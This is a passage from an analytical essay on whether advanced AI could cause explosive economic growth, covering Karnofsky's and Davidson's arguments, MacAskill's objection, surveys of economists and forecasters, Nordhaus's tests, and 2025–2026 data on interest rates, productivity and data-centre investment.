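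In his numerical example, 100 people produce 100 units a year, making a copy of a person takes 10 units, and the people's ideas raise productivity by 5% a year. If they use all their output to make copies, the workforce grows by 10% in the first year. Each worker produces 1.05 units the next year, so the workforce grows by 10.5%. If productivity keeps rising by only 5% a year, the workforce is growing by 20% a year after 14 years and doubling annually after 47 years. If the extra workers also have extra ideas, growth accelerates even faster.

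The example shows clearly why the ability to copy labour matters, but it assumes away most of what economists disagree about. A copied person can do anything the original can, including nursing, plumbing and running a kindergarten, so no task is left that only scarce humans can do. The people in the example also consume nothing and never run short of materials.

The next essay, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, is about digital people, which are closer to something engineers might build. A digital person is a computer simulation of a human mind, perhaps made by simulating a particular brain, that lives in a virtual environment. Karnofsky expects digital people to affect growth more than the Duplicator would, because they could run at perhaps thousands or millions of times human speed. A digital person could also make temporary copies of herself to try a hundred approaches to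 a problem, and keep the one that worked.

Digital people have no bodies, which brings back some of the bottlenecks. Karnofsky thinks this is a minor problem, since digital people could do everything needed to make more computers, and so more digital people. His argument depends heavily on robots, which would have to build the chip factories and power stations.

Digital people also explain why the series is about the most *important* century and not just the fastest-growing one, because they could make a society's arrangements permanent, which fast growth alone need not do. Digital people need not age or die, and whoever controls their environment could program it to reset itself if, say, the wrong party came to power. Karnofsky calls this "lock-in" and finds it disturbing, although the same power could protect human rights permanently. Such a society could also spread to other stars, because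 digital people could live anywhere that computers run. This part of the argument depends on what minds and software can do rather than on growth economics.

### Whether value needs atoms

Many readers of *This Can't Go On* objected that people can get richer without using more matter. A better song, for example, needs no more atoms than a worse one. The economist Bryan Caplan had made the same objection to Hanson in Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009). Caplan imagined a universe containing only one person and a perfect virtual-reality machine, in which whatever the person imagines happens. He asked why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours.

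In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky accepts that this is possible and asks what it would mean. Suppose people discovered an experience so good that the market valued it at 10^71 times the world's current annual output. Someone who valued it that highly and didn't mind risk should accept near-certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and all of them took the gamble, there would still be about a 90% chance that they would all die without having it.

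He then assumes, to be as generous as he can, that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of world output, that a "perfect year" consists entirely of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person having such a year. Growth of 2% a year would reach this level of value in about 9,000 years. Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but the error makes almost no difference. If growth continued for another 1,200 years, each of those people would need a year 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

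Karnofsky adds that the argument was "never meant to be a mathematical proof". He thinks a civilisation able to create so much value would have to understand what makes experiences valuable and how to arrange matter to produce them. It would then probably approach the limit quickly, and would have no reason to grow at only 2% a year for thousands of years.

This is persuasive if 2% growth means 2% more of whatever people value, as Karnofsky explicitly assumes. But statisticians measure growth by comparing each year with the one before, using the prices and goods of the time, and linking the comparisons in a chain. Over a long enough chain, the total no longer measures how much anyone would give up to move from the first year to the last. MacAskill's example is a person who wants dodo meat above all else, and who would regard some people in the past as far richer than anyone alive. So the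 statistics might conceivably show 2% growth for ten thousand years without anybody being willing to take Karnofsky's gamble. Growth in that sense would escape the limit, but only because the statistics would no longer be a good measure of what people value.

### A slow decline

The limit rules out constant growth, but it is consistent with a gradual decline in the growth rate towards zero as well as with an explosion. The Center on Long-Term Risk had described such a decline four years before Karnofsky's series. In De Long's figures, world growth peaked at about 5.9% in 1965 and fell to 3.5% by 2012, although output doubled three times in between. Earlier in history, three doublings of output had normally raised the growth rate.

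The 2017 essay then supposes that growth falls after 1965 roughly as it rose before. Growth would be 1.8% in 2037, 1% in 2082 and 0.25% in 2372. From about 2040 on, the economy would add a steady amount of close to $3 trillion a year. If that continued for 8,200 years, output would be around 340 times its 2012 level, far below the 10^70 times that would use up the galaxy. The essay offers this only as one model that deserves some weight, and concludes that more than 90% confidence in a return to faster growth would be too much.

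Karnofsky allows for stagnation but doesn't think it is the most likely outcome, because his chart of output since 5000 BCE shows growth accelerating. This inference is the weakest step in *This Can't Go On*, because the acceleration stopped in the 1960s. Karnofsky later told Patel that he did not expect infinite growth this century by default, and that something like AI could restart the acceleration.

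Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, warns that even if explosive futures deserve priority from people who care about the very long run, because more seems to be at stake in them, this does not make those futures more probable. He adds that one set of values could also become permanent in a slowly growing world, where people might have a better chance of influencing the outcome because they would have more time.

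### Suspicion of special times

MacAskill's essay is the main philosophical case against the belief that we live at the most important time in history. He first published the argument as a blog post in 2019, before Karnofsky's essays, and Karnofsky treats it as the most serious objection to his view.

If a trillion trillion people are still to come, then with no other information, the chance that you are among the million most influential people ever is one in a million trillion. Even if only a hundred trillion are still to come, it is one in a hundred million. Raising that second chance to one in ten would require evidence about ten million times more likely to appear if you are in that group than if you are not. MacAskill estimates that a typical successful medical trial provides a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive.

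MacAskill thinks that faulty reasoning would explain an argument for one's own supreme importance much better than the truth would. He compares such an argument to a pack of cards that comes out in perfect order. Any particular order of a shuffled pack is extremely improbable, yet we believe our eyes when we see it. If the order is perfect, though, the sensible conclusion is that nobody shuffled the cards. He quotes Li Si, a statesman of ancient China, who urged his king to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

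Karnofsky replies that nobody should start from such a low number. If humanity has billions of years ahead, people alive now are among the earliest, and early people have more chance to affect what follows. He guesses that humanity has a 10% chance of launching a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years. Spread over a hundred centuries, that gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for the launch. He admits that this is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate of a 15 to 30% chance that this is the most important century in one sense or another, so evidence about AI has to justify the difference.

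MacAskill considers fast growth the strongest argument against his view. If technology determines the future, a period of rapid invention is more likely to produce the decisive technology. But he points out that this applies equally to other centuries over the next few millennia. The atom calculation doesn't distinguish this century from those either.

The two are also partly talking about different things. MacAskill calls a time influential if a given amount of money or effort spent then can be expected to do an unusual amount of good, which depends on what people know as well as on what happens. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches summoned storms, and would have done more good by leaving his money to people today. MacAskill infers that we should probably leave our money to people who know more than we do. This is a serious argument about when to give, but it has little bearing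 on whether AI will transform the economy before 2100. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen finds the definition ambiguous, and his paper *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2023) criticises both of MacAskill's main arguments.

The tiny prior is therefore mostly irrelevant to the growth question. It applies to the claim that this century will settle the whole future, and AI could raise growth above 30% without doing that, just as the industrial revolution transformed the economy without fixing everything that came after. A better starting point is how long people have been trying to build such AI. A separate report by Tom Davidson used little more than that and the growth in researchers and computing power, and gave a best guess of 20% by 2100 for AI that could do what humans do. That is lower than Karnofsky's two-thirds, but only by a factor of about three. A person can take Davidson's estimate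 seriously and still find the claims about galaxies and lock-in far-fetched.

### How the argument reached a wider public

Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, took the series to a larger audience in interviews with 80,000 Hours, the journalist Ezra Klein and Patel. 80,000 Hours put the calculation about atoms near the top of its summary, writing that 10,000 years of 2% growth would mean turning every atom in the galaxy into an economy as large as the Earth's. (Karnofsky's figures imply about 10^16 such economies per atom.) Growth must therefore either stop or lead to a civilisation that spans the galaxy, and 80,000 Hours wrote "What a wild time to be alive!" about both prospects.

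Patel doubted that this argument was evidence that AI is about to transform the world. He asked Karnofsky whether a model of when transformative AI arrives would include the growth rate in 2080 as a variable. Karnofsky answered that growth was only one argument in the series, and that the case for AI should begin with what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. He also conceded that, judged by growth alone, this century looks less special than the last one or two.

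Patel also wondered whether people throughout history had believed they lived at a uniquely important time. Karnofsky agreed that most people who believe this are wrong, and that he might be too, but said that if everyone dismissed the idea, the few who did live at such a time would do the wrong thing. He proposed that people who reach this conclusion should act on it within the ordinary rules of decent behaviour, without lying or breaking the law for the sake of the future.

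## What economists and forecasters expected

Davidson also looked at what economists expected, because neither growth models nor physical limits give a probability of explosive growth this century. The most recent and thorough survey he could find was published in 2018 by Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus. He then estimated the probability himself, and growth economists reviewed his report. Researchers have since asked economists directly how fast they expect growth to be if AI becomes very capable.

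### The 2018 survey

The survey was meant to improve climate forecasts, because emissions depend heavily on how rich the world becomes. According to ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth, and its potential climate effects*, the researchers questioned 16 leading economic experts nominated by a panel of their peers. Each expert estimated the median and four other percentiles for average annual growth in income per person up to 2100. The highest was the 90th percentile, the rate that the expert thought growth had a 90% chance of staying below.

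A bell curve fitted to experts' combined forecasts of long-run economic growth had a mean of 2.1% a year and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) shows the first 11 responses, whose central estimates ranged from 0.6% to 4.3%.

Davidson writes in his main text that every expert was 90% sure average growth would stay below 5%. In his appendix he gives the limit as 6%, which is probably right, since the curve fitted to the most optimistic of the first 11 experts has a 90th percentile of about 5.8%.

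These limits apply to an average over 90 years, so they leave some room for explosive growth near the end of the century. Suppose income per person grows by 2% a year from 2010, then switches to 30% a year until 2100. The average is 6.2% if the switch comes in 2085, 4.8% if it comes in 2090, and 3.4% if it comes in 2095. The 90th percentile of the combined curve is about 3.5%, so a typical expert left room for explosive growth only in the last five years or so.

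### Reasons to discount the survey

One of Davidson's three reasons for caution is that few economists specialise in forecasting growth over a century. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant having studied the topic without being an expert. This is a good reason to widen their ranges towards low growth as much as towards high growth.

Davidson also objects that the experts saw growth data only for 1900 to 2000. Nobody reminded them that growth had accelerated over the previous millennia, or suggested that AI might make it accelerate again. This is a more serious problem, because people tend to base estimates on figures they have just seen. A later survey tested whether mentioning AI changes the answers.

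Davidson's best objection is that nobody asked the experts about outcomes they thought less than 10% likely. The bell curve puts the probability of 30% growth far below 1% only because bell curves have thin tails. An expert who privately put the chance at 9% could have given the same five figures, though Davidson doubts that any of them thought it was that likely.

Davidson still calls the experts' views the most compelling evidence that mainstream forecasting offers against explosive growth, because an expert can at least allow for a break in the trend. The usual statistical forecasts assume that growth fluctuates around a constant average. They predict about 2% a year, give or take 1 point, which puts 30% growth more than 25 standard deviations away. Most of the growth models that economists extend to 2100 assume that technology will keep improving at the rate it has since 1900, and they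 predict growth of 1 to 3% a year. Davidson did not know the 16 experts' reasons, and if they relied mainly on such forecasts, their agreement adds little to the evidence from the last century.

### Davidson's 10% and 30%

Davidson's main text puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%. He gets this from a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and a chance of more than one in three that such AI then causes explosive growth. In the summary for general readers, Davidson likewise wrote "at least 10%". These are minimum figures. Appendix G of the full report gives his best guesses, which are about 45% for the AI and 60% for explosive growth if it arrives:

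0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02 ≈ 0.28

The last term is a 2% chance of explosive growth without such AI, for example from computer simulations of human brains. Davidson rounds the total to 30%. He writes that on another day he might say 15% or 60%. He is confident only that the probability is above 10%, so the two published figures are consistent.

The 45% is his probability that someone will develop a "virtual worker", an AI that can do anything a top human worker could do remotely, by 2080. He chose 2080 because growth might take a couple of decades to reach 30% after such AI is developed, although he expects it to take only years. The table shows how he weighs the evidence.

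| Evidence | Chance of a virtual worker by 2080 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's framework, with Davidson's more cautious estimate | 50% | 0.70 | 35 points |
| Surveys of AI researchers | 45% | 0.15 | 7 points |
| Davidson's earlier report on AI timelines | 15% | 0.15 | 2 points |

About four-fifths of Davidson's 30% probability of explosive growth comes from Cotra's framework. He wrote the growth report partly to find out whether economics gave reason to reject Cotra's forecast, so his estimate is not independent support for it. The estimate would have been about 11% if he had used only his own earlier report, and about 43% if he had used only Cotra's best guess of 70% by 2080.

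The 60% is the product of two estimates. Davidson puts 80% weight on theories in which research drives growth, which predict explosive growth if AI can replace workers. He raises this to 90% because some other theories agree, then lowers it to 80% because every model may be unreliable in such a different economy. He then allows a 25% chance that an unexpected bottleneck stops growth from reaching 30%, which gives 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Had he estimated this number directly, he would have said about 75%. The 60% therefore comes mainly from his trust in a class of theories and a guess about bottlenecks, which he had barely researched.

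Explosive growth is not the outcome he thinks most likely. His rounded probabilities, which add up to slightly more than 100%, are:

| Growth of world output this century | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years | 30% |
| Above 5% for more than 20 years, but never explosive | 8% |
| Between 1.5% and 5%, as in recent times | 25% |
| Below 1.5% | 40% |

Davidson calls stagnation "highly plausible" because the semi-endogenous models he favours predict slower income growth as population growth falls. About 35 of the 40 percentage points come from futures in which nobody builds a virtual worker in time. He therefore also forecasts that growth will probably slow unless AI can do most people's work.

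### What the reviewers thought

Eight reviewers allowed Open Philanthropy to publish their comments. Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Leopold Aschenbrenner read the final version, while Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec, Philip Trammell and Ben Garfinkel read earlier drafts.

Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2017 paper on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, praised the report's balance and its explanation of the feedback loops. He agreed that growth had accelerated greatly in the past, but he thought 30% growth "very unlikely" and declined to give a number.

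He objected first to the argument that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and so might rise tenfold again. The ratio depends on the starting point. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was once zero, the ratio is infinite. In his view, history shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points.

Davidson agreed that this weakened his argument, but repeated that the same reasoning would have misled people before growth reached 3%. He also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which excludes periods of zero growth.

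Jones also illustrated how extreme 30% annual growth would be. After 25 years, people would be about 1,000 times richer by his rounded figures (about 700 times at exactly 30%). By comparison, average US income today is only about 100 times the minimum needed to survive. Davidson replied that much past progress went into feeding more people instead of making each person richer. He preferred to say that ten years at 30% would bring about as much progress as the last hundred years.

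Davidson then suggested a way to grow quickly without new kinds of infrastructure. Some people consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while world income averages about $10,000 per person. If AI raised everyone's consumption to $1 million a year within 18 years, output would grow by about 30% a year. Jones replied that this was a different argument, about poor countries catching up, and that bad government and insecure property rights often stop them from using existing technology. Davidson thought AI could help by supplying skills, since skilled migrants to poor countries often earn high salaries there. His example still seems too optimistic about infrastructure, because giving eight billion people the houses and transport of millionaires would take an enormous amount of construction.

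Jones and Davidson disagreed most sharply about bottlenecks. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated that output would quadruple. Both results follow from the formula for essential tasks, assuming workers don't move between tasks, and differ only in the elasticity of substitution. Davidson used two-thirds, while Jones's result implies about 0.37. Nobody has measured this elasticity well for an economy with such AI.

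Jones and Davidson ended up closer in their views than they began. Jones wrote that 30% growth for a limited period, such as a decade, was more plausible than sustained growth at that rate, which over a century would make people 250 billion times richer. Davidson agreed that longer periods were less plausible, and his definition of explosive growth in Appendix G requires only slightly more than a decade.

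Vollrath questioned whether great inventions must lead to growth. If AI made farmland ten times as productive, people might grow the same amount of food on a tenth of the land. This would be good for the environment but would not raise farm output. The example works for food because people want only so much of it. In the whole economy, growth would depend on whether people used the freed land and labour to produce something else.

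In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek found the paper inspiring and its answers necessarily speculative, and questioned its human-centred measure of output. Another reviewer, who spent about seven hours on the report, found its assessment quite reasonable and agreed that AI might cause explosive growth for a while, but doubted that it would last.

The reviews show that some growth economists took Davidson's reasoning seriously, but they are not a survey of the profession. Agreeing that an outcome is possible is also much weaker than giving it a 30% chance.

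### The 2025–2026 survey

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked the question that the 2018 survey had left out. They surveyed economists, AI experts from companies and policy organisations, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy funded the survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete.

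Participants first gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario 14% on average. They gave 47% to a "moderate" scenario, in which AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an expert five days, and 39% to slow progress.

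Participants then forecast US economic growth, both overall and on the assumption that each scenario had come true. These are the median forecasts:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
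| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Most official and private growth forecasts for 2025 to 2029 were around 2%, slightly below the economists' forecasts. No group's median forecast was close to 30%, even in a scenario with rapid AI progress. In that scenario, the typical economist's 80% range for the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%, and the typical AI expert's from 2.3% to 9.3%. Some AI experts expected growth well above 10%.

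This is stronger evidence against explosive growth than the 2018 survey. Participants had to imagine very capable AI, and many of the economists worked on AI or growth, so two of Davidson's three objections are much weaker here. The third still applies because the researchers again did not ask for forecasts above the 90th percentile.

The sample is also a weakness. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and kept responses from 69 economists and 52 AI experts. Only two of the 69 came from the group of especially well-known economists. The researchers adjusted for economists' experience and location but could not adjust for whatever made so few people agree to take part.

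The economists also seem to have imagined something different from Davidson's scenario, in which AI replaces workers throughout the economy. Even with rapid progress, they expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62% now. They expected people to use generative AI in only 62% of working hours, twenty years after AI has surpassed people at most tasks. If adoption is that slow, growth of 3.5% is unsurprising. The low forecasts are therefore better evidence of how quickly economists expect firms to adopt AI than of what would happen if AI did nearly all the work.

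The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists, in their written reasons, often pointed to the decades that passed before electricity and computers raised productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and the time it takes to build power stations. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever had. Participants with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs.

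### Forecasts of AI and forecasts of growth

People may disagree about future growth because they expect different AI capabilities, or because they expect the same capabilities to have different economic effects. Karger and colleagues found that the economists' disagreement about the long run came mainly from different expectations about economic effects. They contrast this with the view of another researcher, Cunningham, that people mostly disagree about what AI will be able to do and would largely agree on the economic effects if they agreed on the capabilities.

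Economic growth can't be predicted from a forecast of AI's abilities alone. In November 2025, for example, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040.

Such a success would be a reason to expect capable AI sooner, but it would affect Davidson's growth forecast much more than the economists'. If Davidson became certain that a virtual worker would arrive by 2080, his probability of explosive growth would rise from about 30% to 60%. The economists' median growth forecast would rise by only about one percentage point if they became certain of the rapid scenario.

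Ege Erdil's views also show why forecasts about AI need to be kept separate from forecasts about economic growth. In a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. His growth forecast is in his earlier review with Besiroglu, which gave roughly even odds of explosive growth if AI that can do most or all human tasks arrives this century.

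## Signs of faster growth in economic data up to 2026

If explosive growth were near, some signs of it should already be visible. A sector must be large before it can raise world output by 30% a year, so it would first have to grow quickly while it was small. Manufacturing did so before the industrial revolution had much effect on total output. Investment and interest rates could change even earlier, because investors act on what they expect.

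In 2021 no major sector was growing at anything like 30% a year, which Davidson found partly convincing as an objection to explosive growth. He thought it made explosive growth unlikely within about twenty years, though he didn't know how early the signs should appear or what they would look like. Machine learning was one possible sign, since a market forecast put deep learning's growth at 42% a year from 2017 to 2023. But plenty of small sectors grow that fast for a while without affecting overall growth.

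### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, one of the researchers behind the 2018 survey, looked for the signs in US data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he tentatively concluded that the singularity, which he defined as growth above 20% a year, was not near.

His tests come from a model in which the number of workers is fixed and "information capital", such as computers and software, becomes 10% more productive each year. The elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital is 1.25, and because this is above 1, machines gradually take over production and growth keeps accelerating. In his simulation, growth rises past the top of the chart after about 70 years, and it passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%.

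Nordhaus (2017), in an earlier version of the article, ran seven tests on data up to about 2014.

| What Nordhaus measured | If an explosion were near | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Shifts slightly away from them | Negative |
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
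| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly | Positive |
| Productivity outside information technology | Speeding up, if statistics miss the gains from computers | No broad increase | Negative |

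Nordhaus's list of tests changed between versions of his paper. As a growth explosion approaches, wages should rise faster and the prices of capital goods should fall faster. Nordhaus also looked for these two changes and found neither.

Nordhaus got the date of 2100 by extending a linear trend. Capital's share was about 40% and had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, so at that rate it would reach 80% in about 85 years. He gave a margin of 20 years either way and called such projections primitive. For information capital, the same method gave a date more than a century away.

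Extending the rise in capital's share in a straight line is a poor way to date explosive growth, because the share does not rise at a constant rate in Nordhaus's own model. He also did not know why the share was rising, and some of the increase may have come from housing or measurement errors. The negative results are more informative, except perhaps the one for the ratio of capital to output. If machines become much more productive, each unit of capital produces more, which lowers that ratio.

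Davidson concluded that the tests lowered the probability of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed it for 2050 to 2100. That seems right, because Nordhaus's data end before most of the recent progress in AI, and Davidson cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others finding that slow productivity growth in one period is almost no help in predicting productivity growth in the next.

### What interest rates imply

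Bond prices may show signs of faster growth before productivity does, because the price of a bond that pays out in thirty years depends on what people expect the world to be like then. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation.

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can demand a higher return. The standard formula is

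r = ρ + γ·g

where r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption, ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. Expecting AI to kill everyone has a similar effect, since there is little point in saving for a future that nobody will see. The test therefore works for optimists and pessimists alike, but it can't tell them apart.

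In their original post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

How much this rules out depends on the probability that people give to transformative AI. Suppose investors see a probability p that, within thirty years, AI will have made them so rich that another dollar is worth almost nothing to them, or will have killed them. A thirty-year bond is then useful only in the other case, so its price falls by a fraction p. This raises its yearly return by about −ln(1 − p)/30:

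| Probability within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 30% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

The effect of a 10% chance of explosive growth would be almost impossible to detect among the other things that move interest rates. Davidson's 30% estimate covers the whole period to 2100, so its effect on a thirty-year bond would be smaller than the table's 1.2 points. Low rates are good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely in the next few decades, but they are compatible with Davidson's estimate.

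The link between growth and interest rates is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". If growth only made today's goods more plentiful, people would have less reason to save, but if it brought new goods, such as a treatment for ageing, they might save to afford them.

Growth may also leave some people poorer. Someone who expects to lose their wages to AI has a good reason to save, which pushes interest rates down. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If that model is right, low bond yields provide very little evidence about AI.

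Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows real interest rates using ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. On 1 July 2026 the lab described these rates as elevated but not clearly outside their historical range, and classed them as "mild evidence" of an AI-driven transformation. An earlier version described them the same way but classed them as neutral. The elevated rates could have other causes, such as persistent inflation or heavy borrowing to pay for data centres. In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*.

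### Nordhaus's indicators in 2026

The Stanford lab kept three of the indicators on Nordhaus's list and added others. In July 2026, it rated six of its twelve indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence. It saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

The two strong ratings, for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of business assets, are less impressive than they sound. The lab compares each indicator with its 2010 level, allowing for normal fluctuations, so an old upward trend can count as strong evidence just by continuing. The lab says in its notes that both series continue their historical upward trend.

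International Business Times reported in December that employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That put 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Capital's share has therefore risen, as Nordhaus's test requires, although the other 50.4% also includes taxes and the earnings of self-employed people. Even if all 50.4% were capital income, capital's share would take 63 years to reach 80% at Nordhaus's rate, until around 2089.

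Productivity growth has not clearly sped up. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in US businesses outside farming had risen by 2.1% in a year, a rate at the low end of the range over the previous two years.

Output growth looks more dramatic. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported that the government's revised estimate of growth for July to September was 4.3%. This is an annual rate, so the economy grew by about 1.1% over the three months. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and the rate had been only 0.2% at the end of 2025. Growth of 4.3% sustained for years would be remarkable for a rich country, but still about a seventh of Davidson's threshold.

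World economic growth shows no sign of speeding up. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.2% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026, while Roodman's fitted curve implies 8.7% for 2026.

One of the lab's indicators tests Davidson's feedback loop more directly than anything on Nordhaus's list. The lab estimates the share of people's spending on electronics that ends up as income for capital rather than workers, counting every supplier. This share would be 100% if machines could build more machines without human help, but it has been flat or slightly falling.

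That does not rule out a takeoff in its early stages. Korinek's list of symptoms starts with rapid scientific progress outside AI, followed by a fall in the value of mental work, then robots that can build more robots, and finally rapid economic growth.

### Building data centres and using them

A data centre adds to output when people build it and again when people use it. The contribution from construction doesn't depend on how well the AI works, so a construction boom can raise growth for a few years even if AI never replaces any workers.

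*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five biggest US technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. US output is about $30 trillion a year. If the extra $380 billion were all spent on American goods and labour, it would add about 1.3 percentage points to growth in 2026. If the firms spent the same amount in 2027 as in 2026, their investment would add nothing to growth that year, because growth depends on the increase in spending.

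Much of the money also goes abroad. An imported chip counts as US investment, but statisticians then subtract it as an import, so it leaves US output unchanged. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that investment in computers and related equipment rose at a 37.4% annual rate in the third quarter. Trade subtracted 3.21 percentage points from growth in the same quarter, according to *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3%* (Niu, 2026), a Chinese news report on the revised figures. Many of the processors and memory chips came from Asia, where they count towards other countries' output.

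The economist Jason Furman estimated that about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025 came from spending on data centres and related investment. Growth would not necessarily have been 90% lower without AI, since some of the workers, money and electricity would have gone to other uses. Rainey notes that data centres crowded out home building, which fell at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter of 2026.

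Growth from using AI should appear mainly as higher productivity, and economists disagree about whether it has. Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade (Fortune, February 2026). He thought the economy was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", but wanted to see several more periods of growth to confirm it. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average of 2%.

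The later figure of 2.1% supports neither view strongly. It is above the 1.4% average for the decade Brynjolfsson used for comparison, but close to the long-run average and well below 2.7%. Growth would have to be far higher than either estimate to point towards explosive growth.

Investment may be more informative as a sign of what the firms expect. Wachter and Wachter argue that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their spending. The companies are evidently betting on very large returns. But all five could be wrong, and some may be investing mainly because they fear falling behind.

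### How quickly a small sector could take over

Revenue is better evidence that people are using AI. Fortune reported in November, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion. The latest figure is equivalent to $68 billion a year, or about 0.2% of US output. Revenue overstates what the company itself adds to output, though, because it buys so much computing from others.

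A sector can go from almost nothing to most of the economy surprisingly fast. Suppose it makes up 1% of output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. After t years, the ratio of the sector to the rest of the economy is

(1/99) × (2/1.03)^t

| Years from now | Sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 7% |
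| 4 | 13% | 15% |
| 5 | 22% | 24% |
| 6 | 35% | 37% |
| 7 | 51% | 53% |

It takes about seven years to reach half of all output, and total growth passes 30% a little earlier. For the first two years, national output alone would look like little more than a good recovery. This is the best reason not to be much reassured by normal growth figures.

Such extrapolations nearly always fail. A new product's first customers are usually the easiest to win, and one firm's sales may come partly from its rivals. The sector also needs buildings, electricity and equipment from an economy that is growing much more slowly. If Anthropic's revenue kept rising twelvefold a year, it would equal all US output in about two and a half years. Its growth has already slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Even 47% a quarter is more than a fourfold increase in a year, so the slowdown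 is no sign that growth is about to stop, but it does show how sensitive the date is to the growth rate.

Nordhaus reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, so a dollar bought about twice as much computing each year. But the Baumol effect, in which falling prices can shrink a sector's share of the economy, kept computers from dominating the economy. In his data, information-processing equipment's share of all capital was falling towards the end of the period. The Stanford lab finds that this equipment's share of business equipment has since recovered, but only to its level in the early 2000s.

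AI use could likewise grow enormously while spending on it levels off. So far, spending has also grown very fast, as Nordhaus's model requires, but from a tiny share of the economy.

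## Whether world output is the right measure of takeoff

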